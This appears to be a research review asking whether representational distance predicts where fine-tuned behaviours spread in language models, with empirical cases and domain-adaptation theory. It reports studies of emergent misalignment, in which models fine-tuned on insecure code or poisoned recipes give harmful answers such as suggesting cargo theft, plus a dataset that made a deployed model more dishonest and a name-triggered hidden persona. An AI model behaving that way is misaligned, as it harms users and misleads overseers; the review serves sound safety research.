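# Can Representational Distance Predict Where Fine-Tuned Behaviours Will Spread in a Language Model?

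## Fine-tuned behaviours that spread, and what a prediction has to get right

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to give a model a new skill or manner, usually in one setting, such as a single kind of task or a single standing instruction. Training in one context often changes the model's behaviour in contexts that the training did not cover. Researchers call this spread, spillover or generalization.

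A developer who could predict where a behaviour would spread could change the data or the instructions beforehand. One possible predictor is representational distance, which is any measure of how far apart two sets of a model's internal representations are. These representations are the long lists of numbers that the model turns every input into. If two contexts produce similar representations, one would expect training in the first to affect the second. Only experiments can show whether the distance predicts spread, and most of those on language models date from 2025 and 2026.

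### Goblins in ChatGPT

In late 2025 OpenAI's models began to use metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt, an instruction the developer places before the conversation, to make the model act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of the traffic.

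OpenAI had trained the personality by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward scored outputs with creature words higher than outputs to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that the rate of mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.5, which never shipped with that personality, still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

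The case shows that spread happens in a product with a very large number of users and that nobody at the company foresaw it, but it provides much less evidence about the mechanism. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model's own outputs, including those that mentioned goblins, went back into later training data, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many such examples. Some of the creature words outside the Nerdy personality may therefore come from direct training on those words, which is not spread in the strict sense. OpenAI also published no comparison with other personalities whose quirks did not spread, so we cannot tell from this case whether closeness between Nerdy and the ordinary assistant contributed to the spread.

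Even the size of the effect depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose mentions triple everywhere, from 3% to 9% of responses under the persona and from 0.04% to 0.12% elsewhere. The quirk has spread completely in proportional terms, but the increase is 6 percentage points under the persona and only 0.08 elsewhere.

The goblins are one example of a wider problem. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, ran an automated search for behaviours that appear in the wrong context and found cases in all seven models they tested, which came from several laboratories. For GPT-5.1, 63% of the search's results were violations in one category and 0% in another. Because the search was designed to find such cases, these rates don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising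 Side Effects*, mention a more serious case in a deployed model, where a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

### Insecure code and archaic birds

Laboratory experiments can supply the controls that a deployed case lacks. The best-known result is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, which a group around Jan Betley and Owain Evans first reported in February 2025. In the journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each response was code with an undisclosed security vulnerability. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-back coding tasks. The researchers also asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would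 do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

The controls matter more than the headline figure. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the example had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Since the second control changed the request but not the code, the content of the trained responses cannot by itself determine how far the behaviour spreads.

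When Betley and colleagues asked for answers inside a Python template, all the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had looked unaffected. Models trained on a second dataset, number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, also showed stronger misalignment the more the test question resembled the training format. Distance measures rest on the same intuition, though here similarity was judged only by eye. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the finding of emergent misalignment to reinforcement learning and to models without safety training, and found features inside the model that predict it.

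The other case, which is harmless and stranger, comes from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), a paper by some of the same researchers. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), each training example asked for a species of bird, and each answer was one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 adopted a broad nineteenth-century persona. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

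Clarke and colleagues reran the experiment on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and put the user name Michael in front of every request answered with an archaic bird name. On general questions that mentioned Michael, 8.1% of the model's answers had the nineteenth-century style. They then kept the archaic examples unchanged and added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names. They describe their automated judge as lenient, so the difference between the two rates is more reliable than either rate alone. The distance between the archaic-bird requests and the test questions, computed on the model before fine-tuning, would have been the same for both runs, so a forecast based only on those two contexts could not have predicted the increase.

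In the goblin case, the same behaviour spread to a new context. In the insecure code and bird name cases, a different behaviour appeared, related to the trained one by what it suggests about the speaker. A distance between contexts is most naturally suited to predicting the first kind of spread. To predict the second, a forecaster also needs some account of which behaviours tend to occur together.

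### What fine-tuning changes and what a distance measures

A language model computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in stages called layers. After each layer, the model has an activation vector for every token, which is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Early layers tend to reflect the wording of the input and later layers the upcoming output, so the choice of layer matters when comparing two inputs.

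In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts paired with desired responses and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. If a layer contains a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. With *r* = 16, the correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*.

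Most experiments on spread use LoRA because it needs less compute. The evidence mostly suggests that LoRA's small correction to the model does not confine a behaviour. Betley and colleagues note in their survey of later work that misalignment emerges even at rank 1 (*r* = 1). *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measures how steeply a trait's rate in an untrained domain rises with its rate in the trained one, on a transformed scale. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slopes under LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by at most 0.13 across five domains. The two methods still differ in some respects. When Clarke and colleagues used full fine-tuning to teach a small Gemma model a hidden trait, the trait disappeared later in training in most runs.

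To compare two contexts, researchers need one vector for each. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) place a system prompt in front of 10,000 passages of web text, record the activation vector at the last input token of each, and take the mean. Two common measures of the distance between these means can give conflicting results. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores their length.

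For the vectors *a* = (3, 4), *b* = (6, 8) and *c* = (4, 3), the nearest neighbour of *a* is *b* by cosine distance, which depends only on angle, but *c* by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The vector *b* points the same way as *a* and is twice as long, so its cosine distance from *a* is 0 and its Euclidean distance is 5. The cosine between *a* and *c* is 24/25, which gives a cosine distance of 0.04, and their Euclidean distance is about 1.4.

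Cosine distance also shrinks when two vectors share a large component, which explains some of the tiny values in the literature. If *a* and *c* each get a third number, 100, their Euclidean distance stays at 1.4, but their cosine distance falls from 0.04 to 0.0001 because they now point in almost the same direction. To tell whether a cosine distance of 0.02 between two system prompts is large or small, we therefore have to compare it with the distances between other pairs from the same model and layer.

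### The prediction problem

Suppose we train a model in a context *s* and evaluate it in a context *t*. The spread to *t* is the difference between the behaviour's rate in *t* before and after training. The distance *d*(*s*, *t*) is computed on the model before training. The hypothesis is that the spread shrinks as this distance grows.

Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model slightly, so a rise in *t* does not by itself show that the trained behaviour spread there. Betley and colleagues controlled for this by also fine-tuning on secure code. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure as having emerged only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the drift the same model shows after benign fine-tuning.

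The scale used to measure a change also matters, as the goblin figures showed. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, convert scores to log-odds before subtracting them. A rise from 1% to 2% then counts as 0.70 and a rise from 50% to 51% as 0.04, so changes in rare behaviours remain visible alongside changes in common ones.

A forecast can promise several different things, and a method that delivers one of them may fail at the rest.

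A prediction may specify the contexts in which a model's behaviour will change. Owain Evans gave an example in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. His team fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A prediction that such data would do some harm would have been less useful than one that specified maritime contexts, because ordinary safety tests are unlikely to cover them.

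A prediction may give the breadth of the change as a single number. Zhao and colleagues use narrowness, the rate of the behaviour in the training context minus its average rate in the others. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under the training prompt and in 40% on average elsewhere, narrowness is 20 points. A score of zero is ambiguous, because a model that never learned the behaviour gets the same score as one that shows it equally everywhere. Hunter and colleagues tried to raise one trait at a time by fine-tuning or prompting, then measured all the others. They excluded runs in which the target trait hardly changed. In the remaining 237 runs, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the target.

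A ranking predicts only the order of contexts or training prompts, from the one where the behaviour will spread most to the one where it will spread least, without estimating the amounts. Zhao and colleagues claim only this for their measure, which is distance from the default persona, the assistant character that a model shows when no system prompt specifies another. They call it a predictor of relative narrowness and explicitly decline to treat it as a calibrated estimate.

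A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the behaviour will occur, because the worst of fifteen prompts might produce it in 40% of answers or in 0.4%. A forecast of rates is calibrated if it matches the observed rates. For yes-or-no outcomes, calibration means that events forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time.

Results from Chen and colleagues show that forecasts can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. They score forecasts of whether a failure will emerge by AUROC, by the Brier score and by accuracy on a test set resampled so that the failure emerged in half of the cases. AUROC is the chance that a case in which the failure emerged received a higher forecast than one in which it did not; guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A small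 statistical model that combined four signals reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same signals, ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206. That is worse than the score of about 0.17 from forecasting 22% every time, which is roughly the share of test cases in which the failure emerged. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because always answering "no" is right 78% of the time.

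### Transfer and spread

Much of the mathematics of distance comes from older machine learning research on a related question, transfer, which is how well a model trained on one task or dataset performs on another. For example, someone who trains a classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones may want to know whether it will still work on reviews of kitchen appliances. The classifier is meant to work on both kinds of review, both have correct answers, and the concern is that performance will drop on the appliance reviews.

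With spread, the worry is reversed, because the danger is that an unwanted behaviour does transfer, as when goblins appear in the answer to a tax question. A theorem of the form "if the distance is small, performance survives" reassures the owner of the review classifier, but it does not cover large distances. Someone who hopes that a distant context is safe from an unwanted behaviour needs the converse, which does not follow from the theorem. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, can change a model's answers to questions about ruling the world, even though the two topics look far apart by any ordinary standard.

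The baselines also differ. A transferred skill usually starts at a high level and loses some of it, while an unwanted behaviour often starts at or near zero, where small absolute changes are hard to measure but may still matter.

### Correlation and held-out forecasts

Most studies of distance and spread report a correlation. Pearson's *r* measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Spearman's coefficient is the same quantity computed on the ranks of the values, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree. R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that a fitted model accounts for. For a straight line with one predictor, it equals the square of *r*. Zhao and colleagues report a mean Pearson correlation of 0.72 between distance and narrowness for the model Qwen3-4B, and a mean Spearman correlation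 of 0.60. A single Pearson correlation of 0.72 would give an R-squared of about 0.52, leaving nearly half of the variation unexplained.

Both coefficients are useful because a single extreme context can produce a high Pearson's *r*. For example, five training contexts might lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 from the default, in some arbitrary unit, with narrowness of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 20 points. Pearson's *r* would be 0.96 and R-squared 0.92, which would look like a near-perfect linear relationship, but Spearman's coefficient would be exactly 0. Narrowness decreases with distance among the four nearest contexts, so the high Pearson's *r* is due entirely to the fifth.

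A held-out forecast reveals this because the forecaster fits the relationship to some cases and then predicts others. A straight line fitted to the four near contexts predicts −15 points for the fifth context, but the actual value is 20. R-squared on held-out cases is negative when the forecasts are worse than guessing the average.

Small samples also make estimates uncertain. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.72 across 15 contexts is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.90. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 models to see whether those that become less truthful after training on bad code also do so after training on bad medical advice. Ten behaved consistently, but with so few models the result was not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.072).

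A researcher with a 36-layer model and two distance measures can compute 72 correlations, and more by varying which tokens to average. Picking the best one after seeing the results will make the method look more predictive than it is. Fixing the forecast before training prevents this.

How much a held-out test proves depends on what the researchers held out. New questions under a familiar system prompt are an easy test. Chen and colleagues made their test hard by holding out both the five most capable models and a set of training datasets, so that every test case paired an unseen model with unseen data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* finds a predictive signal across models too, though its accuracy varies with the held-out model and domain.

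A distance should also predict spread better than simpler methods do. Hunter and colleagues tried to predict how fine-tuning on one trait shifts others. The results of the same fine-tuning on other models correlated with the outcome at 0.71 (Spearman). Asking for the trait in a system prompt and measuring what else changed, which requires no training, gave a correlation of 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 from descriptions of the experiment correlated at about 0.35.

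Random guessing can be a strong baseline for predicting side effects. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read training datasets and pick the side effect from a list of eight. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, but random guessing would have been right in half of them, because many of the datasets had several side effects. Some of the effects also failed to reappear when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data again. When the outcome varies between training runs, no measurement of the model before fine-tuning can predict every result.

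## Theory: when a small distance between contexts guarantees transfer

Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. In its best-known theorem, a classifier's error on the new data is at most the sum of its error on the old data, a distance between the two kinds of data, and a correction term. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) contains a first version, and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) contains the standard form. One step of the proof concerns only how often two classifiers disagree, and that step applies to spread as well as to transfer.

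### The bound and its terms

A domain, in this theory, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that assigns the correct answer to each input. Take the classifier of film reviews from the previous section. Film reviews and their correct verdicts form the source domain, and reviews of kitchen appliances form the target domain. Write εₛ(*h*) for the probability that a classifier *h* is wrong on a random source input, and εₜ(*h*) for the same probability on the target. The developer has correct answers for the source but only unlabelled reviews from the target. The theorem is

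εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

where *d* is the domain divergence and λ is the joint error.

The divergence, called the *H*Δ*H*-divergence, depends on a class *H* of classifiers, which contains everything the training method could return, for example all linear classifiers on word counts. Any two classifiers in *H* disagree on some fraction of inputs, and this fraction can differ between the source and the target. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in *H*, so it lies between 0 and 2.

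Ben-David and colleagues reject a more obvious measure, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of inputs. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample of an arbitrary distribution, and it counts differences that no classifier in *H* could respond to.

λ is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in *H* can achieve. For product reviews it should be small, because a classifier that gives positive weight to praise and negative weight to complaints will do reasonably well on any product. Words like "predictable", which is a complaint about a film but praise for an oven, increase λ. Developers need correct answers from the target to measure λ, and if they had enough of them, they would not need the theorem.

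With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.2 and a joint error of 3%, the target error is at most 5 + 10 + 3 = 18%.

Let *h*\* be the best joint classifier. If *h* is wrong on a target input, either *h* disagrees with *h*\* or *h*\* is wrong too, so the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. By the definition of *d*, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½*d*. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong there, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error plus ½*d* plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of *h*\*.

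The middle move is a lemma in its own right. If εₛ(*h*, *h*′) is the share of source inputs on which two classifiers disagree, then for any *h* and *h*′ in *H*

|εₛ(*h*, *h*′) − εₜ(*h*, *h*′)| ≤ ½*d*

Correct answers play no part in it.

The choice of *H* involves a trade-off, because enlarging the class can lower λ but never raise it, and can raise *d* but never lower it. If *H* contains only "always yes" and "always no", every pair of domains has a divergence of zero, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. If *H* contains every possible classifier, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on the theory of deep learning, describes the bound as "not a magic transfer theorem", because when λ is large the target error cannot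 be small, however similar the inputs are.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

To estimate a divergence, a researcher collects unlabelled inputs from both domains in equal numbers, marks each with its origin, and trains a classifier to recover the marks. The estimate is

2(1 − 2 × the domain classifier's error)

and researchers call it the proxy A-distance. A domain classifier that can only guess has an error of 50%, which gives a distance of 0. A perfect one gives 2. The formula follows from the definition of divergence. Suppose the domain classifier answers "target" for a share *a* of target inputs and a share *b* of source inputs. Its error is the average of 1 − *a* and *b*, so one minus twice the error is *a* − *b*, which is exactly the kind of gap that a divergence doubles.

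The proxy tends to underestimate the divergence, for two reasons. First, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use an approximate method. The classifier it finds may have a higher error than the best one, which lowers the estimate. Second, researchers usually search *H* itself, whereas the bound requires a search over all rules of the form "these two members of *H* disagree here". Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their estimate is a lower bound on the divergence, but a guarantee requires an upper bound.

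Sampling adds a term to the theorem, 4√((2*D* log 2*m* + log(2/δ))/*m*), where *m* is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and *D* is the VC dimension of *H*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on 1,600 word counts have a *D* of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews per domain and δ = 0.05, the term is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Bringing it below 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews per domain. The paper says that its data are far too few for meaningful numbers, and it uses the distance only to compare domains. Later empirical work uses it the same way.

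Other distances compare the two distributions through a different set of functions:

- Discrepancy distance, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) introduced in *Domain Adaptation*, replaces the rate of disagreement with the average of any chosen loss, so that it also covers numerical predictions. For such losses it can grow without limit even between simple distributions, as *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) notes.
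- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of functions built from a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. With the simplest kernel it equals the Euclidean distance between the two mean vectors. The distance between mean activations described in the previous section is therefore a special case, and it misses any difference that leaves the means unchanged.
- Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The proxy A-distance stops at 2 once the domains are perfectly separable, but the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as they move apart.

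### What the lemma implies for spread

The application to spread that follows is not in Ben-David and colleagues' paper, but it needs no mathematics beyond their lemma.

Suppose a response either shows a behaviour or does not, such as mentioning a goblin. Let *h* be the original model and *h*′ the fine-tuned one, each treated as a classifier that labels a prompt "yes" if the model's response shows the behaviour. For simplicity, suppose each model always gives the same response to the same prompt. Then εₛ(*h*, *h*′) is the share of prompts in the training context for which fine-tuning changed whether the response shows the behaviour, and εₜ(*h*, *h*′) is the corresponding share for the evaluation context. The lemma implies that these two shares differ by at most half the divergence.

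Suppose fine-tuning changes the behaviour on 60% of the training prompts. If the best domain classifier has an error of 45%, the divergence is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and the gap between the shares of changed prompts in the two contexts can be at most half of that, or 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning must then have changed the behaviour on at least 50% of prompts in the other context. With an error of 5%, the divergence is 1.8 and the gap can be up to 90 points, so any share is possible.

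| Error of the best domain classifier | Divergence | Share of prompts changed in the other context, if 60% changed in training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | exactly 60% |
| 45% | 0.2 | 50% to 70% |
| 35% | 0.6 | 30% to 90% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0% to 100% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 0% to 100% |

The joint error no longer appears. The theorem included it because transfer depends on correct predictions in the target domain. An unwanted behaviour can spread whether or not the prompts have correct answers, so in this respect the theory fits spread better than it fits transfer.

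The share of changed prompts equals the change in the behaviour's rate if the original model never shows the behaviour. Otherwise, the change in rate can be smaller, because prompts on which fine-tuning switched the behaviour off cancel prompts on which it switched it on. The guarantee for rates is weaker. Each model's rate can differ between the contexts by at most half the divergence, so the change in rate can differ by at most the full divergence. In the example with a 45% error, a rise of 60 points in training guarantees a rise of at least 40 points elsewhere.

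The guarantee requires the domain classifier to be the best member of a class that contains the rule "the original and the fine-tuned model differ on this prompt". A weaker classifier can give a distance of zero between contexts that the model treats quite differently. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which a square is divided into four quadrants, with the source spread evenly over the upper left and lower right and the target over the other two. A domain classifier that uses only one coordinate does no better than guessing, while one that multiplies the two coordinates (measured from the centre) is always right. If fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour exactly where the product is negative, the change would cover the whole source and none of the target, even though the one-coordinate classifier gives a distance of zero. The same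 problem could arise in Clarke and colleagues' experiment on archaic bird names, where the model learned to make its style depend on the user name Michael, which a classifier based on topic would not detect.

Strengthening the class creates the opposite problem. A language model can compute whether a prompt begins with a particular system prompt, so the class has to contain that rule too. The rule separates any two different system prompts without error, however similar their meaning, so the divergence is 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. Restricting the class to rules that ignore the system prompt would assume the answer, because the forecaster wants to find out whether the fine-tuned change ignores it. Under that restriction, if the user's questions come from the same distribution in both contexts, the divergence is zero and spread must be complete.

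A Wasserstein version of the lemma can give a useful bound for two system prompts whose representations are similar but separable. It assumes instead that the probability that fine-tuning changes the behaviour varies by at most *L* per unit of distance between representations. The average probability then differs between contexts by at most *L* times the Wasserstein distance between their representation distributions. However, *L* is a property of the fine-tuned model, so it is unknown before fine-tuning. Contrast examples like those in the bird experiment plausibly raise *L*.

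So a small divergence, measured over the right class, guarantees spread, but a large one does not rule it out. The lemma also implies a necessary condition for narrowness. For a behaviour's rate to differ by 20 points between two contexts, the divergence between them must be at least 0.4, which means some classifier in the class must be able to separate them with an error of 40% or less. Almost any two system prompts meet this condition, which makes a narrow behaviour possible but not necessarily likely.

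### Impossibility results

The bound gives conditions under which transfer succeeds. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* whether a cleverer learning method could do without some of these conditions. They considered a small divergence, a small joint error, and covariate shift, the assumption that an input has the same correct answer in every domain where it occurs.

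One of their examples uses points on a line. The source is the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target is the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The class *H* contains all threshold rules, which assign 1 to everything below some cut-off and 0 to everything above it. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains nearly equal numbers of odd and even points, so with 1,000 points of each kind the divergence is only 0.002. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains. Yet a classifier that assigns 0 to every point makes no errors on the source and is wrong on every target point. The theorem still holds because the joint error is 0.999, which makes the bound 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1, exactly the target error.

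Two theorems generalize this. The first assumes covariate shift and a small divergence, but no guarantee of a small joint error. Under these conditions, for every learner and any sample size, there is a labelling of the target on which the learner's error is at least one half with a probability of at least one half. The second theorem proves the same under covariate shift when the joint error is small but the divergence is not. Both proofs construct two possible labellings that agree on the source and are opposite on the target. The learner sees identical data in either case, and its errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of those errors is one half or more. Covariate shift therefore cannot replace either of the other conditions, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that it becomes redundant once both hold.

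Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

These proofs apply slightly differently to the spread of fine-tuned behaviours. There is no true labelling of the evaluation context, because the forecaster wants to predict what the fine-tuned model will do there, right or wrong. But a training set can still be compatible with opposite behaviours elsewhere. For example, training examples with goblin metaphors under the Nerdy prompt fit both a model that uses them everywhere and one that uses them only under that prompt. Fine-tuning will produce one of these behaviours or something in between, depending on the model and the training method as well as the prompts.

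### Why aligned representations can still fail

After 2010, many researchers used the bound to design training methods. Since divergence adds to the error, they reasoned, one should train a network whose internal representations look the same for both domains and fit a classifier on them. This drives two of the bound's three terms towards zero, but Zhao and colleagues (2019) showed that it can increase the target error.

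In their counterexample, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above it. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain. If the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every distance between them is zero. But the correct label above ½ is now 1 for the source and 0 for the target, and below ½ it is the reverse. Any classifier using this representation is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other at every point, so its two error rates add up to 1. The representation has raised the joint error from 0 to 1, and this can't be detected without labels from the target.

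They also proved a lower bound that applies to any method of this kind. If the representations match perfectly, the source and target errors add up to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of correct labels. This divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose half of the film reviews are favourable but 90% of the appliance reviews are. The divergence is then about 0.15, so the errors add up to at least 7%. The true minimum is much higher, at least 40%, because a classifier that works from matched representations must answer "favourable" equally often in both domains. They concede that the bound is not always the tightest, and in the counterexample above it is zero.

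In experiments on three digit-image datasets with different proportions of each digit, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten training iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) addresses the same weakness by replacing the divergence between inputs with one between joint distributions of inputs and labels. This corrects the theory, but the developer lacks the labels needed to measure the new distance.

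Matched representations can still tell us something about spread. If a behaviour depends only on the representation at some layer, and that representation has the same distribution in two contexts, then any change that fine-tuning makes after that layer affects the same share of prompts in both. The counterexample shows a failure of correctness rather than of spread. For spread, the weak point is the assumption that fine-tuning leaves the earlier layers unchanged. LoRA and full fine-tuning usually change them too, and may teach the model to separate contexts that it previously represented alike, which a distance measured before training cannot take into account.

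### Refinements from 2023 to 2026

The divergence is pessimistic because it allows for the worst pair of classifiers in the class, while a developer cares about only one classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep that classifier fixed and search for a critic, a second classifier that agrees with it on the source and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. The target error is at most the source error plus the critic's gap, which is its rate of disagreement on the target minus its rate on the source, provided that the correct labels would not produce a larger gap. This condition is assumed, so the bound is only "almost" provable. They tested it on 11 collections of image data. For networks trained without aligning the source and target domains, the bound held in 99% of cases and was off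 by 15 percentage points on average. Four rival methods were closer on average, by 4 to 9 points, but overestimated the accuracy in 70% to 88% of cases. For networks trained with alignment, the new bound held in only 75% of cases, because the training had suppressed the features that a critic would need.

The same idea could apply to spread, though Rosenfeld and Garg do not discuss it. A developer could train a second model to show the behaviour in the training context and avoid it elsewhere. If determined attempts failed, ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to keep the behaviour narrow. If one succeeded, a narrow solution would exist, though ordinary fine-tuning might not find it. Clarke and colleagues in effect found such a solution with 20,000 contrast examples.

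Two papers from 2025 improve the search for a critic. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) observes that the critic's two goals, agreeing on the source and disagreeing on the target, conflict where source and target overlap. It uses a domain classifier to give disagreement less weight there. On networks trained without alignment, this cut the average gap between predicted and true accuracy from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds fell from 99% to 93%. The paper leaves language models to future work because "disagreement" and "overlap" would first need definitions that go beyond classification.

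Researchers train the critic on a smooth substitute for disagreement, because disagreement itself is all or nothing and provides no gradient. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that the existing substitutes can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. The measured gap is then too small and the bound too optimistic, which is the same error that a poorly trained domain classifier introduces into the proxy A-distance. With their own substitute, they found a larger gap in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

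*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with a probability distribution over possible tasks. It uses entropy to measure how uncertain the target labels remain once the learner has seen the source labels. This entropy sets a lower limit on the error of any learner. In the example of odd and even points, suppose the even points are either all labelled 1 or all labelled 0. If both are equally likely, no learner can have an expected error below 50%. If one has a probability of 99%, a learner that predicts it has an expected error of 1%. The distance between the odd and even points is the same in both cases.

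To forecast spread, one would need probabilities of this kind for the different ways fine-tuning might extend a behaviour beyond its training context. They cannot be read from the distance between two sets of prompts, because they depend on how an update that fits the training examples also changes the model's outputs on other inputs. Tangent-space overlap measures this effect.

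## Theory: why overlapping gradients force a behaviour to spread

Every input to a language model passes through the same weights, so an update that fits one training example also changes the outputs on other inputs. For small updates, the size of the change on another input depends on how much its gradient overlaps with the training example's gradient. This overlap can differ greatly from how close the two inputs are.

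### The tangent kernel

Let *f*(*x*) be one output of a model on an input *x*, for instance the score it gives to "goblin" as the next word. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) lists, for each weight, the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small amount Δ, also a list with one number per weight, the output changes by approximately ∇*f*(*x*) · Δ. This inner product multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results.

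Gradient descent on a training example *s* moves the weights along ∇*f*(*s*). The step is Δ = −η*g*∇*f*(*s*), where η is the learning rate and *g* is the rate at which the loss rises with the output. Substituting this step gives

change in *f*(*x*) ≈ −η*g* × *K*(*x*, *s*), where *K*(*x*, *s*) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*s*)

*K* is the tangent kernel. When *K* is positive, training that raises the output on *s* also raises the output on *x*. When *K* is negative, the same training lowers the output on *x*, and when *K* is zero, it leaves the output on *x* unchanged to this approximation.

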